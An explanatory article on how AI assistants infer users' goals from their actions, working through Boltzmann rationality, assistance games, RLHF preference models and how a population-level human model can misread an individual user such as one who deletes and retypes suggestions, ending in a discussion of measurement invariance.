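# When a population-level model of human behaviour misreads individual users

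## How an assistant infers a goal from what a user does

Goal inference means estimating what a person wants from what they do. People do this all the time, as when someone sees a neighbour on the doorstep patting every pocket and concludes that the neighbour has lost their keys. Designers of robots and software assistants would like machines to do the same, partly because users rarely spell out everything they want, and partly because the goals designers write down in advance tend to be incomplete. A writing assistant can track which of its suggested sentences the user keeps, a coding assistant can track which completions the programmer accepts, and a household robot can detect when someone pushes its arm aside.

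Such actions carry information only against a background of how people usually behave. Patting pockets is evidence of lost keys because people who have lost their keys tend to do it and other people mostly do not. An assistant therefore needs a *human model*, a rule giving the probability of each action a person might take, given the situation and the person's goal. Goal inference runs this rule in reverse, by means of Bayes' rule:

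P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

The middle term, the likelihood, comes from the human model. The last term, the prior, is the probability of the goal before the assistant has observed anything. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each goal's value by the total over all candidate goals gives probabilities that sum to one.

An assistant starts with little data on any one user, so designers usually fit a single model of human behaviour to data from many people and apply it to everyone. Such a population-level model can be accurate on average and still be wrong about a particular person.

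### Boltzmann rationality

The simplest human model has people always taking the best action for their goal. It is too brittle to use, since a single slip by the user would give the true goal a likelihood of zero and rule it out for good. Most work on goal inference uses a softer assumption, Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s, goal) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a; goal))

Here s is the situation, a is an action, and Q is how good that action is for someone with that goal, including its later consequences. People choose better actions more often, and β sets how much more often. If one of two options is better by one unit, the person picks it 50% of the time at β = 0, which is random choice, 73% of the time at β = 1, and more than 99% of the time at β = 5. The figure approaches 100% as β grows without limit. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the formula as the description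 that assumes the least about a person who, on average, settles for an option within some fixed margin of the best.

β also controls how much an assistant reads into a single action. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that earlier systems often left it at 1 or set it by rule of thumb. They prove that an assistant's belief narrows to fewer and fewer candidate goals as the assumed β rises, and that after a mistaken choice by the user the likelihood of the true goal falls exponentially in β. In their simulations, assuming too high a β did considerably more damage than assuming too low a one, and they advise erring on the low side.

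The formula allows for mistakes, but only random ones. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which describes a system that infers people's goals from ordinary-language accounts of their actions, uses Boltzmann rationality to model "non-systematic deviations from optimality". Random mistakes tend to cancel out over a long enough record, but habits don't, because they shift a person's actions in the same direction every time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues, more fundamentally, that people act for reasons no single utility function captures, so inferring their values at all requires richer models of motivation.

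### Assistance games

So far the assistant has been a spectator. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put it inside a game with the user. An assistance game, as researchers now call it, is a formal setting in which a person and an assistant share one goal that only the person knows at the start. In symbols it is a list:

⟨S, A_H, A_R, T, Θ, R, P₀, γ⟩

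S is the set of situations, A_H and A_R are the actions open to the human and to the assistant (R for "robot"), and T gives the probability of the next situation after both have acted. Θ is the set of possible goals. The reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) depends on the true goal θ, P₀ is the probability of each starting situation and goal, and γ discounts later rewards. Only the person sees θ, but both receive the same reward, so the assistant does well only by finding out what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an optimal pair of strategies exists in which the assistant keeps track of only the current situation and its belief about θ. The assistant updates that belief using Bayes' rule, with a human model supplying the likelihood. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) train a house-building assistant for Minecraft this way and write the human model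 as π_H(a_H | s, θ).

An example from the 2016 paper shows why the choice of human model matters. A person makes two office supplies, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and a robot then makes either ninety of one kind or fifty of each. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the person slightly prefers paperclips and would make two of them if working alone. A robot that starts with no view about θ and expects people to act as if alone would infer from two paperclips that θ lies anywhere between 0.5 and 1. It would then make ninety paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person made one of each instead, the robot would infer near-indifference and make fifty of each, worth 50. The person would give up 0.04 on their own two items but gain 3.2 on the robot's. People who know that an assistant is learning from them therefore have reason to act differently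 from people working alone, and an assistant may misread them if its model only fits people working alone.

The same assumption can limit how much an assistant learns, however rational it takes the user to be. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a person and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, the shape the person wants needs a block at the side, while the other needs a block at the side and one on top, in either order, so a side block fits both. If the robot assumes that people always act optimally and as if alone, it expects a side block with probability 1 under the right goal and ½ under the wrong one. When the person places a side block, a robot that started with a probability of 0.25 for the right goal reaches only 0.4, and it builds the wrong shape. If the starting probability is below one third, the person has no move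 that prevents this.

### Comparisons and chat assistants

Laidlaw and colleagues count the need for a human model among the difficulties of assistance games, and contrast them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chat assistants. It is true that RLHF does not require a prediction of how people will respond to the assistant's next move. But it does contain a human model, in the step that turns people's judgements into a reward. Annotators look at two responses to the same prompt and pick one. The usual assumption about how they pick is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

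P(response 1 preferred to response 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the hidden rewards of the two responses. This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β set to 1. Training consists of finding the rewards that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable, which is goal inference under another name.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made the method work at scale by asking contractors to compare one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They adjusted the human model by assuming that every contractor had the same 10% chance of answering at random, since people still make errors when one clip is obviously better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the field's statistics, point out that the Bradley-Terry formula assumes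 that all annotators share one preference mechanism, although annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model, keeps the same formula.

Jeon and colleagues show that demonstrations, physical corrections and even switching a robot off all fit the Boltzmann form, once the designer has specified which options the person was choosing among. With the off switch, the options are pressing it and leaving it alone. Often nobody observes the options, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about them can make the inference wrong.

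Ordinary use of an assistant produces a lot of this implicit evidence. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes training writing and coding assistants on logs of what users changed. One of its methods treats every edit as a comparison in which the user preferred their own version to the assistant's. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) looks for similar evidence in follow-up messages in chats. For example, a request to label the y-axis of a plot implies that the first plot was inadequate. The paper reports mixed results from training on such signals.

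### The deleted sentence

Suppose a writing assistant suggests a sentence and the user deletes it. The assistant has to infer whether the user is dissatisfied with the kind of sentence it has been suggesting. In the population, dissatisfied users delete a suggestion with probability 0.8 and satisfied users with probability 0.1. Before the deletion, the user is equally likely to be satisfied or dissatisfied.

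A deletion is eight times as probable when a user is dissatisfied as when they are not (0.8 / 0.1). By Bayes' rule, one deletion therefore changes even odds of dissatisfaction to 8 to 1, a probability of 0.889. Three deletions change them to 8 × 8 × 8, or 512 to 1, a probability of 0.998. For most users, it is sensible to conclude that they are dissatisfied.

Some users habitually delete suggestions they like and retype them, perhaps because typing helps them think. If P(delete | satisfied) is 0.7 for such a user and P(delete | dissatisfied) is 0.8, a deletion is only 0.8 / 0.7, or about 1.14, times as probable when the user is dissatisfied as when they are satisfied, so the assistant learns almost nothing from it.

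| What the assistant observes | P(dissatisfied), population-level model | P(dissatisfied), correct model of this user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 deletion | 0.889 | 0.533 |
| 3 deletions in a row | 0.998 | 0.599 |
| 7 deletions in 10 suggestions | 0.99996 | 0.430 |

The last row is a typical record for a retyper who is satisfied throughout. With the correct model, the assistant infers that the user is probably satisfied, but with the population-level model it becomes almost certain that the user is dissatisfied. Each further batch of data makes it more confident in this error.

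This is an instance of a general result about misspecification, the mismatch between the human model an assistant assumes and how the person behaves. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that when no available hypothesis is true, belief concentrates on whichever one is closest to the true distribution of the data. The population-level model includes only two deletion rates, 0.8 and 0.1. The satisfied retyper's rate is 0.7, so belief concentrates on 0.8, which is labelled "dissatisfied". Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that collecting more data does not in general repair a bad likelihood, though it does reduce the influence of a bad prior.

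Statisticians sometimes guard against overconfidence by giving each observation less weight, and Jewson reviews several ways of doing so. If the assistant counts every deletion as half a deletion, three of them yield 0.958 instead of 0.998. The assistant needs more deletions to become as confident, but it still reaches the same wrong conclusion. Lowering β doesn't solve the problem either. If the only options are keeping and deleting, and keeping is better for a satisfied user, Boltzmann rationality puts the probability of deletion at one half when β is zero and lower for any positive β, so no setting reaches 0.7. To represent the retyper, a designer must change the options or their values, because adding noise is not enough.

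The example treats deletions as independent, meaning that once the assistant knows whether the user is satisfied, one deletion doesn't help it predict the next. This assumption is convenient but probably false. A user restructuring a paragraph may delete five sentences for one reason. Habits also break independence, because they make deletions cluster in particular people, which an average rate conceals. Suppose one user in twenty is a retyper, the rest delete just rarely enough when satisfied to keep the overall rate at 0.1, and everyone deletes at a rate of 0.8 when dissatisfied. An assistant whose human model included this mixture would put the probability of dissatisfaction at 0.967 after three deletions, and at 0.938 after seven in ten. It would still be wrong about the retyper, but its confidence would at least be falling.

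Researchers disagree somewhat about how much harm a wrong human model does in less contrived settings. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that when actions vary continuously, a person's true behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the assumed model and still make the inferred reward badly wrong. They regard such cases as artificial. They also prove that, under a smoothness condition that many natural biases satisfy, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. This second theorem supports improving human models, but the error in it is the distance between the assumed model and the person who produced the data. That distance may be large for a retyper even if the model fits nearly everybody else.

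### Three ways to differ from the population

A user can have different goals from the people in the training data. For example, a lawyer may want stiff, archaic sentences that hardly anyone else would accept. An assistant that expects the usual goals then has the wrong prior in Bayes' rule. This is the benign case, because observing the user's actions will correct the mistake as long as the assistant gave the unusual goal some probability at the start and the actions distinguish it from other possible goals.

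A user can also have the same goals as other people but pursue them through different habits, as the retyper does. The likelihood is then wrong, and watching the user for longer may make the inference worse. An assistant sees only actions, and a lawyer who dislikes the suggestions can leave a very similar log to a retyper who likes them, so behaviour alone can separate habits from goals only to a limited extent.

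Finally, users can differ in how they report satisfaction. One person gives five stars to anything adequate, while another has never given five stars. Misreading these ratings is technically also an error in the likelihood, since a rating is an action. It deserves separate treatment because a rating's only purpose is to report a state, and because survey researchers have long corrected for differences in how people use scales. The three differences can occur together in one user.

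Researchers have taken four broad approaches to this problem. The first is to improve the shared model until it predicts people in general, including their odd habits, much better than Boltzmann rationality does. The second is to test whether the same behaviour means the same thing in different people, which psychometricians call measurement invariance, before trusting any inference. The third is to give each user a separate model, so that the assistant doesn't read too much into the retyper's deletions. The fourth is to ask the user, and to leave the assistant's decisions open to correction when the inference is wrong.

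## The case for one accurate model of people in general

The most direct answer to the retyper problem is to keep a single human model and make it better. Laidlaw and colleagues, who trained the house-building assistant for Minecraft, suggest that a human model for chat could start from a language model instructed to act as a person with a given task, perhaps with further training on real conversations. Such conversations are abundant and provide far more data than any individual user will.

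A shared model can also distinguish between kinds of people. Boltzmann rationality describes only one sort of person because it has a single adjustable number, β. A neural network trained on thousands of people can represent beginners and experts, or people who plan and people who improvise, and it can update its predictions as it receives more of a user's actions. On this view, the retyper is misread only because the model of deletion is crude. A model fitted to enough writing sessions would include retypers and give their deletions less weight.

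The argument's last step is that a better model of behaviour gives better goal inference, which is less obvious than it sounds. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that an assistant's belief about a user's goal depends on the entire human model, including the parts about goals the user doesn't have. A model could predict common behaviour very well and still be wrong about people with rare goals.

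### Building houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues provide much of the experimental support for this view. In their task, a person builds a house in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid with an assistant's help. The person can see a translucent blueprint of the finished house, but the assistant cannot. Each block that either of them correctly places or removes earns a point, and each mistake loses one. The task has more than 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than twenty possible goals.

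The training method, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network because no assistant can apply Bayes' rule to 10^400 goals one at a time. The network learns to predict which block the finished house has at each location and what the person will do next. A search procedure uses both predictions to simulate possible sequences of moves and pick the assistant's action. During training, the human model simulates the person's actions. Over many simulated games, the network learns to approximate the goal inference that would be correct if real people behaved like that human model.

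The choice of human model therefore matters a great deal, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. Two were reward-based models, which learned to build houses efficiently by trial and error, without human data. One of these used the PPO algorithm with some added randomness, which approximates Boltzmann rationality, and the other used AlphaZero, the method behind DeepMind's chess and Go programs. Three were imitation models, trained on recordings of play to predict a person's next action. The recordings covered 18 episodes by five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. The person built alone in half the episodes and with an experienced player's help in the other half. The last three, known as piKL models, combined the two approaches by searching for rewarding actions while staying close to an imitation model's predictions.

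Cross-entropy measures how well each model predicted real people's actions. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the action the person took, so lower is better. The imitation and piKL rows below are for the versions trained on all 18 episodes.

| Human model | Cross-entropy, person alone | Cross-entropy, person with assistant | House complete after 10 min | House complete after 20 min |
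|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (roughly Boltzmann-rational) | 12.23 | 12.24 | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 1.99 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 2.20 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 80% | 95% |

If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, a cross-entropy of 1.89 corresponds to giving the person's actual action a probability of about 15%. A score of 12.23 corresponds to about one in 200,000. Giving equal probability to 20,000 actions, roughly the number available in the game, would score 9.9. The PPO model did worse than that because it gave high probabilities to efficient moves that people didn't make.

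The imitation model was the best predictor of single actions, but its small errors accumulated, and it built far more slowly than people do. The piKL model was slightly less accurate per action but built at about the same speed as people. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained one assistant with each human model and tested it with all eight, to see whether it could help only the simulated person it had trained with. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with reward-based models did worst. So a human model that is accurate enough to be useful to an assistant has to get whole sessions right as well as single actions. The test covered a narrow range of people, though, because six of the eight models came from recordings of the same five people and the other two were near-perfect builders.

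The test with real people is more impressive. Sixteen participants each built the same Minecraft house five times. After a practice attempt, they built it alone, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with an expert human player, in an order that varied between participants. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer building actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. Several were struck by how it learned from corrections, removing similar blocks after they broke one or two wrong ones.

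This is good evidence that a human model based on five people can work for others without adjustment to the individual. It is weaker evidence about unusual people, because the ratings are averages over sixteen participants and building from a blueprint leaves less room for odd habits than writing does. The gap between 3.1 and 1.7 also doesn't measure the value of the human model alone, since the two assistants differ in whether they plan ahead.

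Laidlaw and colleagues make a further point that matters for the retyper. Their imitation models have a memory of the episode so far, and they note that such a model can implicitly represent a mixture of different people. In symbols, if there are several types of person k,

P(next action | history, goal) = Σ_k P(type k | history, goal) × P(next action | type k, goal)

The model uses the history to weight each type of person, so after a few clumsy moves it gives more weight to beginners and predicts more clumsy moves. Removing the memory raised the cross-entropy for solo play from 1.89 to 2.13, so the memory helps prediction. Some of that gain may be unrelated to types of people, since anyone who has just laid three blocks in a row is likely to lay a fourth. And training data from five people covers at most five types.

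### From a better human model to a better guess at the goal

Hong and colleagues, whose two theorems came up earlier, distinguish π*, the way the person really behaves, from π̃, the human model the assistant assumes. The person's true goal is θ*. The assistant picks θ̃, the goal under which π̃ makes the recorded actions most probable. The mismatch between the two rules, in a given situation, is their KL divergence:

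D_KL(π* ‖ π̃) = Σ_a π*(a) log(π*(a) / π̃(a))

The divergence is zero when the person's rule and the model's rule agree, and it grows when the person often does things to which the model assigns low probability. Cross-entropy is this divergence plus the person's unpredictability. That unpredictability is the same for every model tested, so the 10.25 gap in cross-entropy between the PPO and piKL models for solo play comes entirely from their difference in divergence.

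Under the first theorem, a tiny mismatch between the model and a person can ruin the inference. For any human model, any dataset of continuous actions such as steering angles, and any tolerance ε, there is a possible person whose behaviour diverges from the model by less than ε in every situation. The recorded actions are the most likely ones for that person, but the squared error in their inferred goal is more than half the largest squared distance between any two goals.

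The proof constructs such a person after the actions have been recorded. It chooses a true goal far from the one the assistant will infer, then invents a person who behaves as the model predicts, except that when they have this goal they strongly prefer the exact actions in the record. If someone steered at 31.42 degrees, the invented person has a strong preference for 31.42 degrees and none for 31.43. Each resulting spike in probability can be so narrow that it contains almost none of the total, so the divergence between the model and the person shrinks towards zero. But all the recorded actions fall on the spikes, so they are very strong evidence for the true goal, and an assistant whose model has no spikes misses that evidence. The construction needs continuous actions, because with only a few possible actions, greatly raising the probability of one would noticeably increase the divergence.

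Hong and colleagues make two assumptions that exclude such contrived cases from their second theorem. The first is that exactly one goal fits the data best under the true human model, which rules out cases where several goals would produce the same behaviour.

The second assumption is strong log-concavity, which applies to both the true and the assumed behaviour. When the log-probability of an action is plotted against the goal parameter, the curve must bend downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. Each action then points to a single region of goals. Hong and colleagues give the intuition that if chocolate becomes more rewarding, someone who already prefers it to vanilla will not switch to vanilla. They also give a counterexample, a 3 × 3 grid in which moving up is the best move when the goal parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between,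 so an upward move points to two separate regions.

Under these assumptions they prove that

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E_s[D_KL(π*(· | s; θ*) ‖ π̃(· | s; θ*))]

The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred goal. The right side is the divergence between true and assumed behaviour, averaged over the situations the person gets into. For a large dataset, the bound follows from the assumed model's average loss, which at any goal is the person's own unpredictability plus the divergence between their behaviour and the model's predictions for that goal. The inferred goal has the lowest loss, so the loss at the true goal exceeds that minimum by at most the divergence at the true goal. Log-concavity means that the loss rises by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the inferred goal, so the squared distance to the true goal is at most 2/c times that divergence.

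The constant c reflects how sharply actions distinguish between goals. When c is large, even a mediocre human model is enough to infer the goal fairly well, but when c is close to zero, the bound is too loose to be useful.

Hong and colleagues used small simulated worlds to test how the accuracy of a human model affects the accuracy of the goals inferred with it. In one, a traveller chooses between a nearby stopping point worth 1 and a distant destination worth 3, with lava on the way and a 30% chance that any step goes astray. The simulated traveller either underestimated that chance or cared too little about the future, while the model used to infer its goal was noisily rational. In another, based on the game Lunar Lander, the task was to infer the landing pad's location from the flights of simulated pilots who misjudged their engines or were still learning. In both worlds, the error in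 the inferred goal was small when the human model diverged little from the simulated person.

Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred goal fell as the assumed model moved step by step from near-perfect flying towards the way these people flew. But the experiment has a serious limitation for the question of unusual users, because the researchers merged the ten players' recordings, trained one imitation model on them, and used it as the "true human". They were therefore inferring the goal of a population-level model, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would have worked for any of the ten.

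Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to all three of the theorem's foundations. First, squared distance measures error poorly. Multiplying every reward by a thousand produces a large distance without changing what the person wants, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs are close together but describe opposite wishes. Second, a unique best-fitting goal is rare in practice. Third, Hong and colleagues leave open whether strong log-concavity holds in ordinary cases. Skalse and Abate use a distance that is zero only when two reward functions give the same ranking of all possible ways of behaving, and work out exactly which mismatches keep the error below a chosen threshold. They conclude that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors".

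The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues describe conditions under which the error shrinks along with the divergence, while Skalse and Abate show that no such guarantee holds in general. A better human model should usually give better inferences, as it did in the simulated worlds, but a small divergence does not guarantee that the inferred goal is nearly right. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that no realistic human model will ever be completely free of misspecification, so this caution will remain relevant however good the models become.

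### The wrong kind of mistake

Divergence measures the size of a mismatch, but the kind of mismatch also matters. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. They measured how much probability an assistant gave to the person's true goal. When the assistant treated a systematically biased person as noisily rational, its inferences could be worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its prior.

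In one of their examples, a short-sighted person on a grid walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to enter into their planning. An assistant that assumes noisy rationality infers that the person considered both rewards and values the nearby one nearly as much as the distant one.

Irrationality in itself did little harm. With the correct human model, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality could make a person's preferences easier to infer than a fully rational person's. One driving simulation gave the driver one of four possible sets of preferences. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whichever set they had, so the assistant learned almost nothing. The average of −log p for the true preferences was 1.383, against 1.386 for a blind guess among the four. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would go off the road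 to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged normally. This difference in behaviour helped the assistant infer the driver's preferences, and the average fell to 0.690.

Chan and colleagues also found that the assistant often did much better when its model of a person had the right kind of bias in the wrong amount than when it assumed noisy rationality. This is encouraging for designers of shared models, who cannot measure everyone's biases exactly. But each simulated person had only one bias, and the assistant's model was given the kind in advance. A real population has many kinds of bias, and a model built around the most common kind would have the wrong kind for everybody else.

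An assistant can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing from, a danger Jeon and colleagues had already raised in their work on implicit choices. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw a cheaper packet with more peanuts will conclude that the shopper likes flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

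Freedman and colleagues sorted errors about a person's options by how the real and assumed lists of options overlap, and by whether the best option was open to the person. They simulated these errors on small grids and measured regret, the reward the robot loses by using the wrong list. Median regret was zero for every type of error, so most errors did no harm, but some did a lot. When the two lists overlapped only partly and only the robot's list included the best option, average regret was 2.06 and the worst case was 24.7. If the robot's list also included everything on the person's, the average was only 0.23.

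The robot's inferences are worst when the best option a person actually has is the worst of those the robot assumes they had. In one simulation, a person had two long routes through lava and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that shorter, safer routes had also been available, so it inferred that the person preferred long routes with a lot of lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. Users of a writing assistant differ in which options they know about. Someone who doesn't know that the assistant can rephrase a sentence on request may delete one that only needs a small change. A model of typical users, who do know this, will overestimate how strongly that person rejected the sentence.

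### An average can hide a minority

Hong and colleagues' bound depends on the divergence for the person whose goal the assistant is inferring. Training a shared model minimizes the average divergence over everyone in the data. Suppose 95% of users have a divergence of 0.02 from the shared model and 5% have a divergence of 1.0. The average is

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1.0 = 0.069

which looks like an excellent fit. If c is the same for everyone, the limit on the squared error is nevertheless fifty times as high for the minority as for the majority, or about seven times as high in terms of distance. These are upper limits, and the minority's actual errors may be smaller, but the theorem gives them little protection.

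The figures are realistic for deletions. A satisfied retyper deletes suggestions at a rate of 0.7 where the population-level model assumes 0.1, which gives a divergence of 1.03. A user who deletes one liked suggestion in six has a divergence of only 0.02. (Satisfaction in that example is a yes-or-no matter, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but the divergence means the same thing.)

The average can improve even when a model serves the minority worse. If a new model cuts the majority's divergence to 0.005 but raises the minority's to 1.1, the average divergence falls from 0.069 to 0.060, and a designer who looks only at the average will adopt the new model.

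Defenders of the shared model can reasonably reply that the minority accounts for 0.05 of the 0.069, or 72%, so training strongly pushes the model to fit them better. The model can do so only if it has information that separates them from other people. In the population described earlier, one user in twenty is a retyper and satisfied users as a whole delete at a rate of 0.1. A model without memory must use a single rate for all satisfied users, and 0.1 is already the best one. Its average divergence is 0.057, and more data will not reduce it.

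One remedy is to change what training minimizes. Worst-group training looks for the model whose worst result for any group is as good as possible. A survey of preference training, *RLHF* (2025), includes a version whose core is

min over models, max over weights w, of Σ_g w_g × (average loss in group g)

Here an imaginary opponent repeatedly shifts weight towards the group the model fits worst. In the deletion example, this raises the assumed deletion rate for satisfied users from 0.1 to 0.36. The model's divergence from the retyper's behaviour falls from 1.03 to 0.24, while its divergence from everyone else's rises from 0.006 to 0.24. The table shows what an assistant would then infer about a retyper who is satisfied throughout and deletes 70% of suggestions.

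| Human model | P(dissatisfied) after 10 suggestions | After 100 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rate, best on average (0.1) | 0.99996 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |
| One rate, best for the worst-served group (0.36) | 0.890 | above 0.9999 | above 0.9999 |
| Mixture with one retyper in twenty | 0.938 | 0.545 | 0.067 |

A model that compromises between two kinds of people may describe neither of them. With worst-group training, the assistant is a little less sure at first but then makes the same mistake, because 0.7 is still closer to the dissatisfied rate of 0.8 than to 0.36. In exchange for this small improvement, the assistant learns less from each deletion by the other nineteen users.

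Recent methods for training on mixed preferences are more refined. *PAFO* (2026) starts with a reward model trained on everyone, which tends to learn the majority's preferences, and trains a copy further on data from the minority. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) judges each response relative to the rewards typical of its preference group, so that larger groups don't outweigh smaller ones. *STaR-DRO* (2026) tracks which groups a model handles badly and gives them more weight. Its experiments concern categories of text, and it proposes preference training as an extension.

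All of these methods need groups, and *PAFO* uses group labels during training. Labels are available for some differences between people, such as language or country, but nobody labels users as retypers, and a designer who knew enough to do so could correct the human model directly. *PAFO* also produces a separate reward model for the minority, which is a step away from one model for everyone.

A mixture does better because it doesn't need labels; it infers from a user's own record which kind of person they probably are. In the table it eventually identifies the retyper correctly, but slowly. The rates 0.7 and 0.8 are so close that each suggestion provides very little evidence, and retypers are rare enough that the initial odds strongly favour the other explanation. The odds become even after about 106 suggestions, provided the user's satisfaction doesn't change. The mixture can only identify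 the retyper if it includes satisfied people who delete at a rate of 0.7. A shared model that estimates an individual user's traits in this way is close to a separate model for each user.

Researchers can add more kinds of people to a mixture by simulating them. Work on zero-shot coordination, in which an agent cooperates with partners it has never trained with, commonly uses a varied population of simulated partners. *CollabBench* (2026) uses language models to play partners with fifteen personality profiles in two cooperative games. With these partners instead of standard ones, agents needed 9.3% more steps in a household task and scored 23.1% lower in a cooking game. Training a small language model with varied partners improved its efficiency by 19.5% on average. For the household task, the training profiles were slight variations on the fifteen test profiles, so the improvement there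 is weak evidence that the model would do better with other kinds of partners.

Other studies separate training partners from test partners more strictly. *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) trains an agent with sixteen partners who differ in style and skill, then tests it with sixteen others generated by the same procedure. Zhang (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, also varies the environment and tests with new partners in new environments, reasoning that real users bring both. Passing these harder tests is evidence that a shared model can cope with strangers. But sixteen new partners from the same generator are new individuals of familiar kinds. Their habits are those the designers thought of and any others the procedure happens to produce, so the population will include someone like the retyper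 only by luck.

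## The case for first testing whether behaviour means the same thing across groups

Data from more kinds of people helps an assistant only if its designer knows when the same action means the same thing in all of them. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities, attitudes and other states that nobody can observe directly, have dealt with this problem for decades. If older people score higher than younger people on a life-satisfaction questionnaire, they may be more satisfied, or they may read the questions differently. Psychometricians advise finding out which before comparing or averaging the groups' scores.

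The advice also applies to personalization. A designer has good reason to give two groups different assistants if their goals differ. If only their habits differ, the designer should correct how the assistant interprets their behaviour.

The property to check is measurement invariance. The psychometrician William Meredith defined it in 1993, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use his definition:

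F(X | state, group) = F(X | state)

X is a person's response, such as an answer or a click, and F gives the probability of each possible response. Invariance requires that people in the same state have the same chance of giving each response, whatever group they belong to. The groups can still differ in their states; for example, one may be more satisfied than the other. The condition fails for retypers, who delete far more suggestions than other satisfied users do. Sühr and colleagues argue that when invariance fails, either the test is flawed or the thing it measures differs between the groups.

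### Loadings and intercepts

Most tests of invariance use a factor model, in which several responses depend on one hidden state. For each response, or "item",

x = intercept + loading × state + error

The intercept is the expected response of someone whose state is zero. The loading is how much the response rises when the state rises by one unit, and the error covers everything else that affects the response. *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* (Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) describes three levels of invariance, which differ in how much of this equation must be the same in every group.

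Configural invariance requires only that the same items reflect the same state in each group. Loadings and intercepts may differ, so researchers cannot yet compare numbers between groups. Metric invariance adds equal loadings. A one-unit rise in the state then has the same effect on responses in every group, and researchers can compare how strongly the state relates to other things. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, so researchers can also compare group averages.

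Suppose satisfaction runs from 0 to 10, and a writing assistant records how many of twenty suggested sentences each user keeps. Users in group A keep 6 + satisfaction on average, and users in group B keep 3 + satisfaction. The loadings are equal, so an update that makes everyone two points more satisfied adds two kept sentences in both groups. But comparing raw counts between the groups would be misleading, because a user who keeps ten sentences has a satisfaction score of about 4 in group A and about 7 in group B. If group B kept 3 + 0.5 × satisfaction, metric invariance would fail as well, and the same update would seem half as helpful there.

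A single count cannot show whether group B is less satisfied or has a lower intercept, since either would lower the count. Researchers need several items to distinguish the two. If group B is less satisfied, its responses to all the items should be lower, in proportion to the items' loadings. If only one response is lower, that item probably works differently in group B. Even with several items, researchers cannot distinguish a less satisfied group from one whose general reserve lowers every response in those same proportions.

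### Testing one level at a time

To test for invariance, researchers fit the configural model, then force the loadings to be equal across groups, then the intercepts. The models are nested, meaning each is a restricted version of the one before, so no restriction can improve the fit. If the fit gets much worse, the groups probably differ in whatever the researchers just forced to be equal.

Researchers traditionally judge "much worse" with a chi-square test, but in large samples this test rejects invariance over trivial differences. Many therefore look at changes in two fit indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) compares the model with one in which the items are unrelated, and is close to 1 when the fit is good. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity, and is close to 0 when the fit is good. Zercher and colleagues report that,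 for samples above 300, researchers usually reject invariance if CFI falls by more than 0.01 and RMSEA rises by more than 0.015.

*Generative AI Use and Critical Thinking Dispositions in Higher Education* (Kırcaburun, 2026) reports a recent example of failure. In the study, 441 Turkish-speaking and 218 English-speaking students answered four questionnaires about using generative AI. The table shows how the fit changed at each step.

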